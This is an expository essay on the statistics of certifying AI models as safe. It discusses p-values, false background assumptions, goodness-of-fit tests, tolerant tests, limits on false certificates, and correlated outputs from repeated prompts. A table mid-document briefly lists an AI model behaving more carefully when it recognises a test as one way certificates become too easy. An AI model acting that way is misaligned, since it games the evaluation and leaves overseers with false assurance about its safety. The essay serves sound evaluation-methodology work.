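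But the argument of Greenland and colleagues requires only that some fault other than a false test hypothesis could have made the p-value low, not that the p-value detect every fault. Mayo agrees that this can happen, and writes that if false assumptions prevent researchers from computing a legitimate p-value, the value "is not really 'about' anything". In lecture slides, Mayo (2024) says that a small p-value only "indicates" a discrepancy until an audit has tested the assumptions. So neither side would let a developer issue a certificate based on a p-value of 0.0497 before somebody has examined the judge and the prompts. They disagree about whether that examination is part of what the p-value tests, but this makes little practical difference as long as somebody does it.

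Greenland and colleagues ask for complete assurance that the other assumptions are correct. In *Tour IV More Auditing*, a chapter of her 2018 book on statistical testing, Mayo asks only that the actual error probabilities be "approximately and conservatively related" to the reported ones. She accepts that all statistical models are false but calls this trivial, since a model that reproduced every detail of the world would be useless. By her standard, the developer in the running example can tolerate an imperfect judge if the chance of a false certificate stays close to 5% or below it.

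The chapter illustrates this with work on pest control by Jerzy Neyman, one of the founders of hypothesis testing. Neyman first tried to describe the spread of insect larvae across a field with a distribution that treats each larva's position as independent of the others. It fitted badly because moths lay their eggs in batches and the larvae crawl slowly, so they stay in groups. He then devised a distribution that allows for clusters. He knew it was not exactly true either, but it was good enough for the problem.

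Many statisticians share this attitude to approximation. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, write that inference can be reliable even when the model's assumptions don't hold exactly, though a model that passes every check is still open to criticism. Mayo and Hand (2022), in *Statistical significance and its critics*, argue more broadly that the main criticisms of significance tests come from misunderstanding and misuse. That is a fair reply to people who want to abolish the tests, but a developer who never checks the judge is misusing the test by both Mayo's and Greenland's standards.

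### Trafimow: every statistical model is false, so testing is useless

Mayo's post was a reply to the psychologist David Trafimow, who makes a much stronger claim than Greenland. In *Distinguishing Between Models and Hypotheses*, Trafimow (2024) writes *M* = *H* + *A*, where *M* is the null model, *H* the test hypothesis and *A* the background assumptions. This matches Greenland and colleagues, but Trafimow adds that *A* is false in every psychology study, so *M* is known to be false before anyone collects data. He concludes that researchers learn nothing by rejecting *M* and make a mistake if they fail to reject it. He wants journals to turn away papers that use significance tests.

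Greenland thinks p-values can usefully describe how well a statistical model fits the data, even when nobody believes the model. Trafimow sees no point in measuring evidence against a model already known to be false.

Mayo took Trafimow to mean that researchers should always reject the null hypothesis, which would imply that every vaccine works. Trafimow replied in the comments that this distorted the claim, which was about the null model, and that a null hypothesis can be true. The complaint is fair, because the remarks Mayo quotes from the debate do refer to the model. Trafimow gives the example of a survey that tests whether half of Americans favour the Democratic Party. If the researcher by chance samples mostly Democrats, the p-value could be 0.00000001, and the right conclusion would be that something is wrong with the null model, which includes the assumption of random sampling. A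 developer could likewise get a very small p-value because the test prompts were unusually easy.

This example supports Greenland's view as much as Trafimow's. To show that tests are useless, Trafimow also has to deal with assumptions that are false but nearly true, or "in the ballpark" in the paper's words. The paper argues that near-truth is not enough, because a p-value doesn't measure how wrong *M* is, and because "*M* is false" doesn't imply "*H* is false" even if *A* is nearly true.

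Both reasons are correct for an assumption stated exactly, but researchers can often replace an exact assumption with a range. It is almost certainly false that the judge catches every harmful output, but it may well be true that it catches at least 99% of them. Trafimow accepts that a hypothesis about a range can be true, and a background assumption can have the same form. The developer can then calculate the p-value for the worst case in that range. For 3,000 clean outputs and a judge that catches 99%, the p-value is 0.0512, which is slightly too high for a certificate, but 25 more clean outputs would bring it below 0.05. The other background assumptions would need similar treatment, and some are harder to weaken, but testing is not impossible in principle.

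Trafimow recommends estimation instead, arguing that a slightly wrong statistical model gives a slightly wrong estimate. But as the last calculation shows, the p-value from such a model can also be only slightly wrong. Estimates don't protect against large faults either. If a judge misses every harmful output, the estimated harmful-output rate is zero, which looks even more reassuring than a p-value of 0.0497. Mayo similarly objects that if false models made p-values worthless, they would make confidence levels and likelihood ratios worthless too.

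### Whether the checks can ever be complete

If the developer has to check the background assumptions separately, the certificate is no more reliable than those checks. Christian Hennig, a statistician at the University of Bologna, raised this problem in two questions under Mayo's post.

One question was what a "correct" p-value would be when the assumptions are false. Mayo answered that the term makes sense in cases such as selective reporting, where the reported p-value differs from the one researchers should have reported.

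Hennig also questioned a method of checking that Mayo takes from Cox, which uses part of the information in the data to estimate the quantity of interest and the rest to criticise the statistical model. Hennig asked whether the assumption that the information can be split this way also needs testing, and suspected that checks of this kind "will always be incomplete". Mayo's reply did not address this.

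The running example suggests that Hennig is right and that the problem can be severe. If the outputs are independent and equally likely to be harmful, the number of harmful ones contains all the information about the rate, and the developer can use the order of the labels to check those assumptions. Given the number, every order is equally probable, so if a developer found ten harmful outputs and all ten came in a row, there would be good reason to doubt independence. When no outputs are harmful, which is the best result for the AI model, the only possible order is 3,000 harmless labels in a row, so the labels give the developer no way to check the assumptions.

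A check can also detect that an assumption is false without identifying which one. Mayo's chapter describes a test based on how often a series of measurements changes direction. In one dataset, the test gives strong evidence that the measurements are not "independent and identically distributed", but it cannot show whether they depend on one another or come from a changing distribution. Philosophers call this *Duhem's problem*, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued that experiments always test hypotheses in groups. Mayo's solution is to run more specific tests, which often works, although each has its own assumptions.

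Hennig develops the objection in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), a collection of reviews of Mayo's book. Data cannot distinguish between all statistical models, and some kinds of correlation are undetectable even in principle, so Hennig wants researchers to ask how much the error probabilities would change under departures from the model's assumptions that no check can rule out. In *Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020), Hennig calls it misleading to suggest that researchers can check model assumptions and ultimately fulfil them.

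Hennig (2024) still supports significance tests in *Statistical tests in five random research papers of 2024*, defending the basic intuition that an event that is very improbable under a statistical model is evidence against that model. Hennig adds that the choice of test suggests the direction in which the model fails. If all 3,000 outputs are labeled clean, the null model fails by predicting too many harmful labels. There may be fewer harmful outputs than the model allows, or the judge may have missed them.

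Developers therefore need evidence from outside the 3,000 labels. In Mayo's eclipse example, the astronomers found the distorted mirror by photographing stars whose positions they already knew. A developer can similarly give the judge outputs that experts have already labelled, or compare the test prompts with records of real use.

Documentation can also provide evidence about the assumptions. Michael Lew, who also commented on Mayo's post, doubts that statistical analysis is the best way to check random sampling and independence. He thinks the people who collected the data can settle such matters more easily by describing how they did it. Greenland, on the opposite side of the debate, similarly concludes that statistical results become reliable only when they rest on valid, public documentation of how the data came about. Random selection is valuable because a documented random draw makes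 some of the assumptions true by design.

Outsiders can check less than the developer can. If a developer threw away an earlier sample that contained harmful outputs, no analysis of the 3,000 clean outputs would reveal it. Greenland and Rafi list the absence of unreported selection among the assumptions that readers of a study can't test.

### Which false assumptions lead to false certificates

In a certifying test, a false background assumption can produce false certificates only if it makes low p-values too common. If it makes them too rare, it causes safe AI models to fail.

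| Background assumption | Makes low p-values too common | Makes low p-values too rare |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is accurate | It misses harmful outputs | It flags harmless outputs |
| The prompts represent real use | They are easier than real requests | They are deliberately provocative |
| People will use the same system | The developer removes a filter after the test | The developer adds a filter after the test |
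| The AI model behaves as it does in use | It is more careful when it recognises a test | It is less careful because it takes the test for a game |
| The developer reports every result | The developer repeats the test and reports the lowest p-value | A critic repeats the test and reports the highest p-value |

The effects can be large, and they can make a certificate either too easy or too hard to get. If a developer tests an AI model whose rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 on three separate samples of 3,000 outputs and reports only the best result, the chance of a false certificate rises from 5% to 14%. An AI model with a rate of 1 in 10,000 normally has a 74% chance of passing, but if the judge also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless outputs, that chance falls to less than 4%. This second error doesn't leave the public less protected, but it usually denies the developer a certificate that the AI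 model deserved.

Some false assumptions are harmless, such as the binomial calculation's assumption that every output is equally likely to be harmful. This is never quite true, but if the outputs are independent, unequal probabilities with the same average make a completely clean sample less likely. Suppose the developer sends 3,000 prompts, of which three always lead to harm and the rest never do. The average rate is 1 in 1,000, but the AI model cannot pass because a clean result is impossible.

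A fault that makes low p-values too common can produce false certificates only for AI models whose harmful-output rate is at or above the threshold. If a judge misses half of all harmful outputs, a model with a rate of 1 in 10,000, which is below the threshold, passes 86% of the time instead of 74%, and each of those certificates is true.

Whether a fault raises or lowers the p-value also depends on the kind of test. A judge that misses harm makes the AI model look safer in both kinds, because it raises the p-value in a detection test, where the developer then reports no significant harm, and lowers it in a certifying test, where the developer then issues a certificate. Selective reporting can also go either way. Greenland and colleagues criticise researchers for assuming that it always favours significant results, because people with a stake in the null hypothesis may prefer non-significant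 ones. A developer benefits from a significant result in a certifying test and a non-significant result in a detection test.

It follows from Greenland and colleagues' argument that a low p-value alone cannot show that the harmful-output rate is below the threshold. The argument applies equally whether the test's faults are trivial or enormous, so it can't be used to judge how far a certificate might mislead. For an AI model with a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of a false certificate is 5.1% if the judge misses 1% of harmful outputs and 74% if it misses 90%.

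Greenland and Rafi warn that modest violations of assumptions can easily move a p-value across a cut-off. If the judge misses just 1 harmful output in 500, the correct p-value is above 0.05 rather than 0.0497. But this change adds only about 0.03 percentage points to the risk of a false certificate, which would hardly matter to anyone deciding whether to use the AI model.

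## Testing fit when the statistical model is known to be approximate

A false background assumption can have a trivial or enormous effect on a certificate, so the developer needs to know how far the null model is from the truth. A *goodness-of-fit test* compares a whole statistical model with data, but with enough data it rejects nearly every statistical model, including very good ones. Statisticians therefore also test whether a statistical model is close to the truth instead of exactly true. Their measures of closeness also give a limit on the rate of false certificates when the null model is only approximate.

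### How a goodness-of-fit test works

Suppose a developer knows from records that 40% of real requests to an AI model concern programming, 30% writing, 20% health and 10% law. A random sample of 3,000 requests should contain about 1,200, 900, 600 and 300 of each. The developer's test set contains 1,260, 870, 590 and 280. The *chi-squared statistic* measures the discrepancy:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected = 60²/1,200 + 30²/900 + 10²/600 + 20²/300 = 5.5

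Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2018), in *Significance testing without truth*, calculate the p-value for such a discrepancy by simulating many samples from the statistical model and finding the share whose discrepancy is at least as large as the observed one. Here the p-value is 0.14, so the developer can't reject the hypothesis that the test set is a random sample with the same mix of topics as real use.

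### Berkson's problem

Now suppose the developer has 30,000 prompts with the same percentages. The chi-squared statistic is 55 and the p-value is about 7 in a trillion, although the mix of topics is no worse than before. For fixed percentages, the statistic grows in proportion to the sample size.

The statistician Joseph Berkson described this problem in *Some Difficulties of Interpretation Encountered in the Application of the Chi-Square Test* (1938). *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) quotes the main passage. Berkson argued that if a researcher fits a normal curve to some 200,000 real measurements of any kind, the p-value will be "small beyond any usual limit of significance". The researcher therefore knows in advance that the test will reject the normal curve, and Berkson concluded that such a test "is no test at all". There also seems to be no point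 in testing a smaller sample instead, because a large sample ought to be better than a small one.

A slightly biased coin shows how this happens. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.501 and a researcher tests whether it is fair. The share of heads in *n* tosses has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, so the typical test statistic is

*z* = (0.501 − 0.5) / (0.5/√*n*) = 0.002√*n*

| Tosses | Typical *z* | Chance of rejecting fairness at the 0.05 level |
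|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.6 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 52% |
| 10,000,000 | 6.3 | over 99.99% |

A *z* of 2.0 corresponds to a p-value of 0.046, and a *z* of 6.3 to about 3 in 10 billion. The coin is the same in every row and gives one extra head per 1,000 tosses. That bias would not matter to a referee who uses the coin to decide which team kicks off.

Lindsay and Liu found the same pattern in real data. They plotted the blood pressures of 1,239 women against a normal curve and found a close match except at the extremes, which they thought would satisfy many statisticians, but a standard fit test rejected the normal curve with a p-value of 0.0016. The same test did not reject a normal curve for the heights of 2,603 women until Lindsay and Liu rounded the heights to whole centimetres. Rounded heights can't be exactly normal, because a normal variable is not restricted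 to whole numbers, but the rounding would matter for few uses of the data.

They propose reporting a *credibility index*, the sample size at which a fit test would reject the statistical model half the time. For the blood pressures it is 315 with one test and 220 or 240 with two others, so samples of 100 would look much like samples from a normal curve. For the coin it is about 960,000 tosses. The index is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between the statistical model and the truth, so a coin with a probability of 0.502 has an index of only 240,000. Unlike a p-value, the index does not depend on how much data the researcher collected.

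Berkson's problem is awkward for AI developers because they can easily generate large samples of outputs. If a regulator required every null model to pass a fit test, developers with small samples would usually pass, and those with millions of outputs would usually fail.

### Discrepancies larger than chance

Perkins and colleagues defend fit tests against this objection. They accept that many useful statistical models are obviously false before anyone collects data. In their view, researchers run a fit test to decide whether the discrepancy between the statistical model and the data is larger than random fluctuation would produce, not to decide whether the statistical model is true.

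This answers Berkson's complaint that the small test is pointless. With 10,000 tosses, the standard error is 0.005, five times the coin's bias, so the researcher learns that the data are too few to reveal any departure from fairness. With ten million tosses, the bias is more than six times the standard error, so the researcher learns that the bias is real. But the developer of an AI model also needs to know whether a real discrepancy is large enough to matter, and the p-value can't show this alone because it depends on both the size of the discrepancy and the size of the sample.

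The choice of statistic matters too. In *An introduction to how χ² and classical exact tests often wildly misreport significance* (2018), Perkins and colleagues criticise the chi-squared statistic for dividing by expected counts that may be close to zero. If the statistical model predicts 0.01 requests on some rare topic and one arrives, it adds 98 to the statistic. When there are many rare topics, these jumps can hide a real discrepancy in the common ones. Perkins and colleagues recommend also using the root-mean-square difference between observed and expected shares, which doesn't divide by expected counts.

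That remedy has a drawback for tests of harmful outputs. Suppose 0.1% of real requests concern weapons and a test set of 3,000 prompts contains none. The root-mean-square difference hardly changes, and even the chi-squared statistic rises by only 3, which is not significant on its own. Yet those missing requests could account for most of the harm. Lindsay and Liu advise researchers to choose a test that is sensitive to the failures they consider most important, so a general comparison of topics would be a poor choice here.

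### Replacing the exact hypothesis with a neighbourhood

The other response to Berkson is to change the hypothesis. According to Lindsay and Liu, Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1954 to enlarge it to include every distribution that differs too little from the original to matter in practice. For the coin, the researcher could test whether the probability of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51. With ten million tosses, the researcher would then almost never reject the hypothesis for the coin with probability 0.501, but would almost always reject it for one with probability 0.52. Hodges and Lehmann said little about how to choose the limits.

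A statistical model usually has more than one probability in it, so researchers need a general measure of distance. The *total variation distance* between two distributions *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event:

TV(*P*, *Q*) = max over all events *A* of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

The distance between the biased coin and a fair one is 0.001. For distributions over categories, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences. The shares of topics in the developer's test set differ from those in real use by 2, 1, 0.33 and 0.67 percentage points, so the distance is 0.02, whether the set has 3,000 prompts or 30,000. The *neighbourhood* of a reference distribution contains all distributions within a stated distance of it.

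A *contamination neighbourhood* is a narrower set. It contains every distribution of the form

(1 − ε)*P*₀ + ε*Q*

where *P*₀ is the reference distribution, *Q* can be any distribution at all and ε is the level of contamination. Most of the data come from *P*₀, and a share ε comes from somewhere else. Every such distribution is within total variation ε of *P*₀, but the reverse does not hold, because contamination can add anything but can't remove more than a share ε of what was there.

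The difference can decide whether a certificate means anything. Suppose the null model gives each label a probability of 0.001 of being "harmful", and take ε = 0.01. Contamination can lower that probability only to 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099, so the chance of 3,000 clean independent labels is at most 5.1%. Within a total variation distance of 0.01, the probability can fall to zero, and then a clean sample is certain. The first case might describe a test set with 1% of irrelevant prompts. (The reverse case, in which real use includes requests that the test lacked, is much less forgiving.)

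del Barrio, Inouzhe and Matrán (2019), in *On approximate validation of models*, built a fit test for contamination neighbourhoods. It relies on the fact that a distribution is a contaminated version of *P*₀ if and only if one can recover *P*₀ by removing or down-weighting a share of at most ε. Statisticians call this *trimming*. The test has three steps:

1. Trim up to a share ε of the sample, in whatever way brings the rest closest to *P*₀.
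2. Measure the remaining gap by the *Kolmogorov distance*, the largest difference between two cumulative distribution functions.
3. Reject the hypothesis if the gap is larger than a cut-off *c*.

If the data come from the neighbourhood, the chance of rejecting it is at most 2exp(−2*n*(1 − ε)²*c*²), which shrinks very quickly as the sample grows. The chance of missing a distribution that lies clearly outside the neighbourhood shrinks in the same way. With 1,000 observations and 10% contamination allowed, del Barrio and colleagues can detect a gap of 0.063 with at most a 1% risk of false rejection and a 5% risk of missing the gap. With enough data, an ordinary fit test rejects any model that is only approximately correct.

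They also use the procedure to measure fit, defined as the smallest level of contamination at which the data's distribution belongs to the neighbourhood. In one simulation, 10% of the data came from a normal distribution centred three standard deviations away from the rest. With samples of a few thousand, the test almost always rejected when they trimmed much less than 10%, and almost never when they trimmed 11% or more. When the contaminating data were concentrated near the centre, where they looked less unusual, the same pattern appeared only with tens of thousands of observations. By the same definition, the biased coin is a fair coin with 0.2% contamination, and that level doesn't depend on the number of tosses.

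### Tolerant tests

Particle physicists have the same problem. They look for new physics by comparing collision data with the predictions of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. They can't calculate those predictions exactly, so they use simulators, whose settings come from earlier studies or mathematical approximations. With enough collisions, a test could reject the simulated prediction just because the simulator is slightly wrong. Physicists therefore define a set of plausible predictions and claim a discovery only if the data are inconsistent with all of them.

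*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2026) studies how much harder this tolerance makes testing. In a *tolerant test*, the hypothesis is that the true distribution lies within a distance ε₀ of the reference distribution, and the alternative is that it lies at least ε₁ away. If ε₁ is too close to ε₀, no test can reliably tell these apart. The *critical separation* is the smallest difference ε₁ − ε₀ at which some test can keep both kinds of error low.

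For distributions over *d* categories and a sample of *n* observations, the critical separation in total variation distance has three regimes. The formulas require that *d* is not much larger than *n*. They also leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so the values in the last column, for a million observations in 10,000 categories, are only orders of magnitude.

| Regime | Tolerance ε₀ | Critical separation | Example |
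|---|---|---|---|
| Free tolerance | up to 1/√*n* | *d*^(1/4) / √*n* | Tolerance of 0.001, separation of 0.01 |
| Interpolation | from 1/√*n* to √(*d*/*n*) | *d*^(1/4) × √ε₀ / *n*^(1/4) | Tolerance of 0.01, separation of 0.03 |
| Functional estimation | about √(*d*/*n*) | √(*d*/*n*) | Tolerance of 0.1, separation of 0.1 |

In the free tolerance regime, allowing for a slightly wrong reference distribution doesn't make departures harder to detect, because the sample is too small to reveal such an error. In the interpolation regime, the smallest detectable departure grows with the square root of the tolerance, so it about doubles when a physicist's simulator becomes four times as uncertain. In the functional estimation regime, testing is as hard as estimating the distance itself, so the researcher might as well estimate it.

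Kania and colleagues also found that the chi-squared test tolerates less error than a simple alternative. They consider *d* quantities, each measured with random noise of variance 1/*n*, and test whether the sum of their absolute true values is close to zero. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squares of the measurements, and the alternative, the *plug-in statistic*, adds up their absolute values. Both tests are as good as any other when the hypothesis is that the sum is exactly zero. But the chi-squared test keeps its power only up to a tolerance of about *d*^(1/4)/√*n*, while the plug-in test keeps its power up to about *d*^(1/2)/√*n*, which is ten times larger when *d* is 10,000.

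This happens because the chi-squared statistic squares each deviation. A deviation of ε₀ in one quantity adds ε₀² to the statistic, while the same total spread evenly over all *d* quantities adds only *d* × (ε₀/*d*)² = ε₀²/*d*. A researcher who wants to tolerate the concentrated deviation has to set the cut-off above ε₀², and a deviation spread evenly over 10,000 quantities must then total 100ε₀ to add as much. Large deviations also make the chi-squared statistic more variable, which does not happen with absolute values. The result depends on measuring distance by absolute values, so it does not show that the plug-in test is better for every purpose.

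Kania and colleagues suggest that researchers who can't say how wrong the reference distribution might be report the *tolerance factor*, the largest ε₀ at which the tolerant test still rejects. With ten million tosses and 50.1% heads, the p-value is 3 in 10 billion and the tolerance factor at the 0.05 level is 0.00074. Anyone who believes that coins in general are fair only to within 0.001 can tell from the tolerance factor, but not from the p-value, that this coin is unremarkable.

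### A limit on the rate of false certificates

The null hypothesis in the certifying test allows any harmful-output rate at or above 1 in 1,000, so a developer doesn't have to assume an exact rate. But for each rate *r*, the null model assumes that the 3,000 labels are independent and that each has a probability of exactly *r* of being "harmful". If an AI model has a rate of 1 in 1,000 but the judge labelling its outputs is slightly faulty, the null model doesn't hold, so the 5% limit on false certificates doesn't apply.

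Total variation distance extends the limit to such cases. Let *P*₀ be a distribution of the whole sample of 3,000 labels that belongs to the null model, and let *P* be the true distribution. Suppose the total variation distance between them is at most δ. Issuing a certificate is an event, and by definition the two distributions can't differ by more than δ in the probability of any event. Therefore

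*P*(certificate) ≤ *P*₀(certificate) + δ ≤ 0.05 + δ

In *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, Berrett and colleagues (2018) prove a limit of this form for tests of whether two variables are related after accounting for a third. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) extends it to *sequential tests*, in which researchers check the evidence repeatedly and may stop as soon as it is strong enough. For these tests, δ has to cover all the data collected up to the point where they stop.

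The distance δ concerns the sample as a whole, and small errors in single draws add up. Suppose the true distribution of each label is within 0.0001 of the one in the null model, and the draws are independent in both. A statistician can then imagine generating the two samples side by side, so that each true label matches its counterpart from the null model with a probability of at least 0.9999. The probability that all 3,000 pairs match is at least 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.74. Whenever they all match, the test gives the same result on both samples. The distance between the two whole-sample distributions is therefore at most

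δ = 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.26

and the limit on false certificates rises from 5% to 31%.

The same expression appears in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023). The paper tests whether doctors' decisions contain information that an algorithm lacks, by swapping the decisions within pairs of similar patients. Because the patients in a pair are never quite identical, each pair introduces an error of up to ε, and *L* pairs raise the limit on false positives by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^*L*.

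### Why 31% is a worst case

An error of 0.0001 per draw could mean that the judge misses one harmful output in ten, so it labels an output "harmful" with probability 0.0009 instead of 0.001. The probability of 3,000 clean labels is then 0.9991³⁰⁰⁰ = 6.7%. The 31% limit is much higher because it uses very little information about the error. With more information, the developer can lower it.

| What the developer uses | Most that the error can add | Limit on false certificates |
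|---|---|---|
| Each draw is within 0.0001 of the null model | 0.26 | 31% |
| The two label rates, through Pinsker's inequality | 0.088 | 14% |
| The exact distance between the whole-sample distributions | 0.070 | 12% |
| The exact probability of 3,000 clean labels | 0.017 | 6.7% |

Pinsker's inequality puts an upper bound on the total variation distance using the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the average of log(*P*/*Q*) under *P*. This divergence adds up over independent draws, so δ² ≤ *nK*/2, where *K* is the divergence for one draw, here 0.0000052.

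Even the exact distance gives too high a limit, because it is set by the event whose probability differs most between the two distributions. In this example, that event is finding two or fewer harmful labels, but the certificate depends only on finding none. *Is the regression F-test doubly robust?* (2026) applies the same point to a test that compares regression models. The paper uses the Kolmogorov distance between the actual and assumed distributions of the test statistic as a limit on the extra false positives, then tightens that limit by using only the tail in which the test rejects.

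Without such extra information, though, nobody can lower the limit of 5% + δ. Suppose that in 27% of test runs the judge's software fails at the start and labels everything harmless. The labels are then no longer independent, since they all depend on the same failure. An AI model exactly at the threshold gets a certificate with probability 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.05 = 31%. This equals the limit, because the whole-sample distance from the null model is 0.26. Berrett and colleagues show that, in one of the procedures they study, some test statistic brings the false-positive rate arbitrarily close to the limit, and *Maxway CRT* (2022) proves a similar result for a related procedure. In both cases the statistic has to be the one most sensitive to the error in the null model, and Berrett and colleagues expect the simple statistics that researchers normally use to give a lower false-positive rate.

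Even in normal use, a small error in the assumed model can greatly raise the false positive rate. *Pearson Chi-squared Conditional Randomization Test* (2021) reports a simulation in which the test assumed a standard deviation that was off by 4%. By Pinsker's inequality, the true distribution of each draw was within 0.027 of the assumed one in total variation distance. The false positive rate should have been 10%, but it was 18.6% with one method of setting the cut-off and 59.5% with another. A version of the test that allows for an error of this size kept the rate below 10%.

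### Why more data can make it worse

A larger sample gives a test more power, but it can also weaken the guarantee, because δ grows with the number of draws if each draw has the same small error. With an error of 0.0001 per draw, δ can reach 0.26 with 3,000 outputs and 0.95 with 30,000. At 0.95, the limit of 5% + δ is 100%, which rules nothing out. Alur and colleagues note the same trade-off in their test as the number of pairs increases.

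The actual rate of false certificates can rise too. The table shows an AI model with a harmful-output rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 and a judge that misses one harmful output in ten. At each sample size, the developer sets the pass mark to keep false certificates at or below 5% under the null model.

| Outputs | Most harmful labels that still earn a certificate | Actual rate of false certificates | Limit of 5% + δ |
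|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 6.7% | 31% |
| 30,000 | 20 | 10% | 100% |
| 300,000 | 271 | 54% | 100% |

With three million outputs, a false certificate is almost certain. The judge in this example flags 0.9 outputs per 1,000, which really is below the threshold, and with enough data the test will detect that. This is Berkson's problem again. A large sample leads a researcher testing fit to reject a statistical model that is only slightly wrong. Here the developer earns the certificate by rejecting the null model, so a developer with a large enough sample is almost certain to earn the certificate if there is even a small error in their favour.

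However, a judge that misses one harmful output in ten is unlikely to lead to a certificate for an AI model whose rate is far above the threshold, even with a large sample. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000. If the model's rate is above 1 in 900, the judge flags more than 1 output in 1,000, and the chance of a certificate stays below 5% at any sample size. As the sample grows, false certificates increasingly go to models with rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 900. A developer who knows the size of the judge's error can guard against these too by testing against a stricter threshold.

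### Why passing a fit test is not enough

A developer who issues a certificate only if the null model first passes a fit test may still face these problems, because the inequality that limits false certificates also limits how often the fit test can detect an error. If the whole-sample distance between the truth and the null model is 0.26, no fit test at the 0.05 level can detect the difference more than 31% of the time from that sample. An error large enough to raise the rate of false certificates from 5% to 31% would go undetected at least 69% of the time.

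Smaller errors are even harder to find. The developer would need about 760,000 labels to have an 80% chance of telling a label rate of 0.0009 from one of 0.001. The developer would also have to know already that the AI model's true rate is 0.001, because otherwise the lower label rate could just as well come from a safer AI model.

A fit test is also a detection test, so failing to reject the null model does not show that it is correct. Ebner (2023) makes this point about a test of whether waiting times follow an exponential distribution, in *The test of exponentiality based on the mean residual life function revisited*. The paper also describes a remedy called *neighbourhood-of-model validation*. As in an equivalence test, the researcher chooses a tolerable distance from the statistical model and has to reject the hypothesis that the true distance is at least that large. Kania and colleagues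 show that equivalence testing and tolerant testing have the same critical separation, apart from constant factors.

With 10,000 tosses, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 passes the ordinary test of fairness 48% of the time. To show instead that the coin is within 0.01 of fair, the researcher would need between 4,983 and 5,017 heads, and this coin would produce a count in that range at most 5% of the time. A perfectly fair coin would do so only 27% of the time, so the researcher would want many more tosses.

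Developers can use this reversed test to support some background assumptions, for example that the mix of topics in a test set is close to the mix in real use, or that a judge agrees with experts on a separate set of outputs. Relying on the limit of 5% + δ takes a lot of extra data, though. Berrett and colleagues consider researchers who estimate the assumed distribution from separate data. If the distribution has *k* unknown quantities, δ is of the order of √(*nk*/*N*), where *n* is the size of the test sample and *N* the size of the separate one. To make δ small, a developer with 3,000 test outputs would need far more than 3,000 separate observations, even if the judge's miss rate were the only unknown.

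The reversed test also covers only the features its statistic measures. A close match in topics does not show that the test prompts are as difficult as real ones. And because δ concerns the distribution of the whole sample, a developer who has drawn 3,000 outputs has only one observation from that distribution. Treating the outputs as 3,000 separate observations requires assuming they are independent, and a fit test cannot detect some forms of dependence.

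## When sampled outputs are not independent

The p-value of 0.0497 comes from multiplying 3,000 probabilities together, which is correct only if the outputs are independent. Many test sets break this assumption because they contain several outputs for each prompt, and a model that has answered a prompt harmfully once is more likely to do so again. If the developer's 3,000 clean outputs came from 100 prompts sampled 30 times each, the p-value can be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.90, depending on how much the harmful-output rate varies between prompts.

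### One hundred prompts with thirty outputs each

Outputs from a single prompt are independent in the sense that, if the developer starts a new conversation each time, one answer has no effect on the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) relies on this independence to estimate failure rates for individual prompts by sending each one up to 100 times. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) found almost no dependence between repeated attempts at the same problem.

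But each prompt has its own harmful-output rate, θ, which all 30 of its outputs share. If the developer draws a prompt at random and the first output is harmful, the prompt probably has a high rate, so the next output is more likely to be harmful too. The *intraclass correlation* is the correlation between the labels on two outputs from the same randomly drawn prompt:

ρ = Var(θ) / (*r*(1 − *r*))

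Here *r* is the average rate over all prompts and Var(θ) is the variance of the prompts' rates. The correlation ρ is 0 if every prompt has the same rate, and 1 if each prompt always gives the same result. When harm is rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second output from the same prompt is harmful if the first one was. With an average rate of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.5, that chance is about 50%, compared with 0.1% for independent outputs.

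If the correlation is 1, the 29 repeats of each prompt add no information, so the developer has in effect tested 100 outputs. The p-value is 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.90.

For correlations between 0 and 1, statisticians often use the *beta-binomial model*. It assumes that the prompts' rates follow a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The average rate is α/(α + β) and the correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so an average of 0.001 and a correlation of 0.5 give α = 0.001 and β = 0.999. Most prompts then almost never produce harmful output, but about 1 in 1,400 does so more than half the time.

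The probability that all 30 outputs from one prompt are clean is then

0.999/1 × 1.999/2 × 2.999/3 × … × 29.999/30 = 0.996

The first factor is the chance that the first output is clean. The second, 0.9995, is the chance that the next is clean given that the first was, and so on. Each factor is closer to 1 than the one before because every clean output makes it more likely that the prompt is safe. Each repeat is therefore less informative than the last. For 100 prompts, the p-value is 0.996¹⁰⁰ = 0.67, so an AI model exactly at the threshold would pass this test 67% of the time instead of 5%.

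### Effective sample size

A common shortcut is to convert the correlated outputs into an equivalent number of independent ones. Correlation multiplies the variance of the measured rate by the *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of outputs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between outputs from the same prompt. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. For 30 outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 15.5, so the 3,000 outputs are equivalent to about 194 independent ones. Bay and Yearick point out that the effective number of outputs per prompt can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this example, however many the developer draws.

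| Correlation | p-value under the beta-binomial model | Effective sample size | p-value from the effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 3,000 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.072 | 2,326 | 0.098 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 769 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 194 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.90 |

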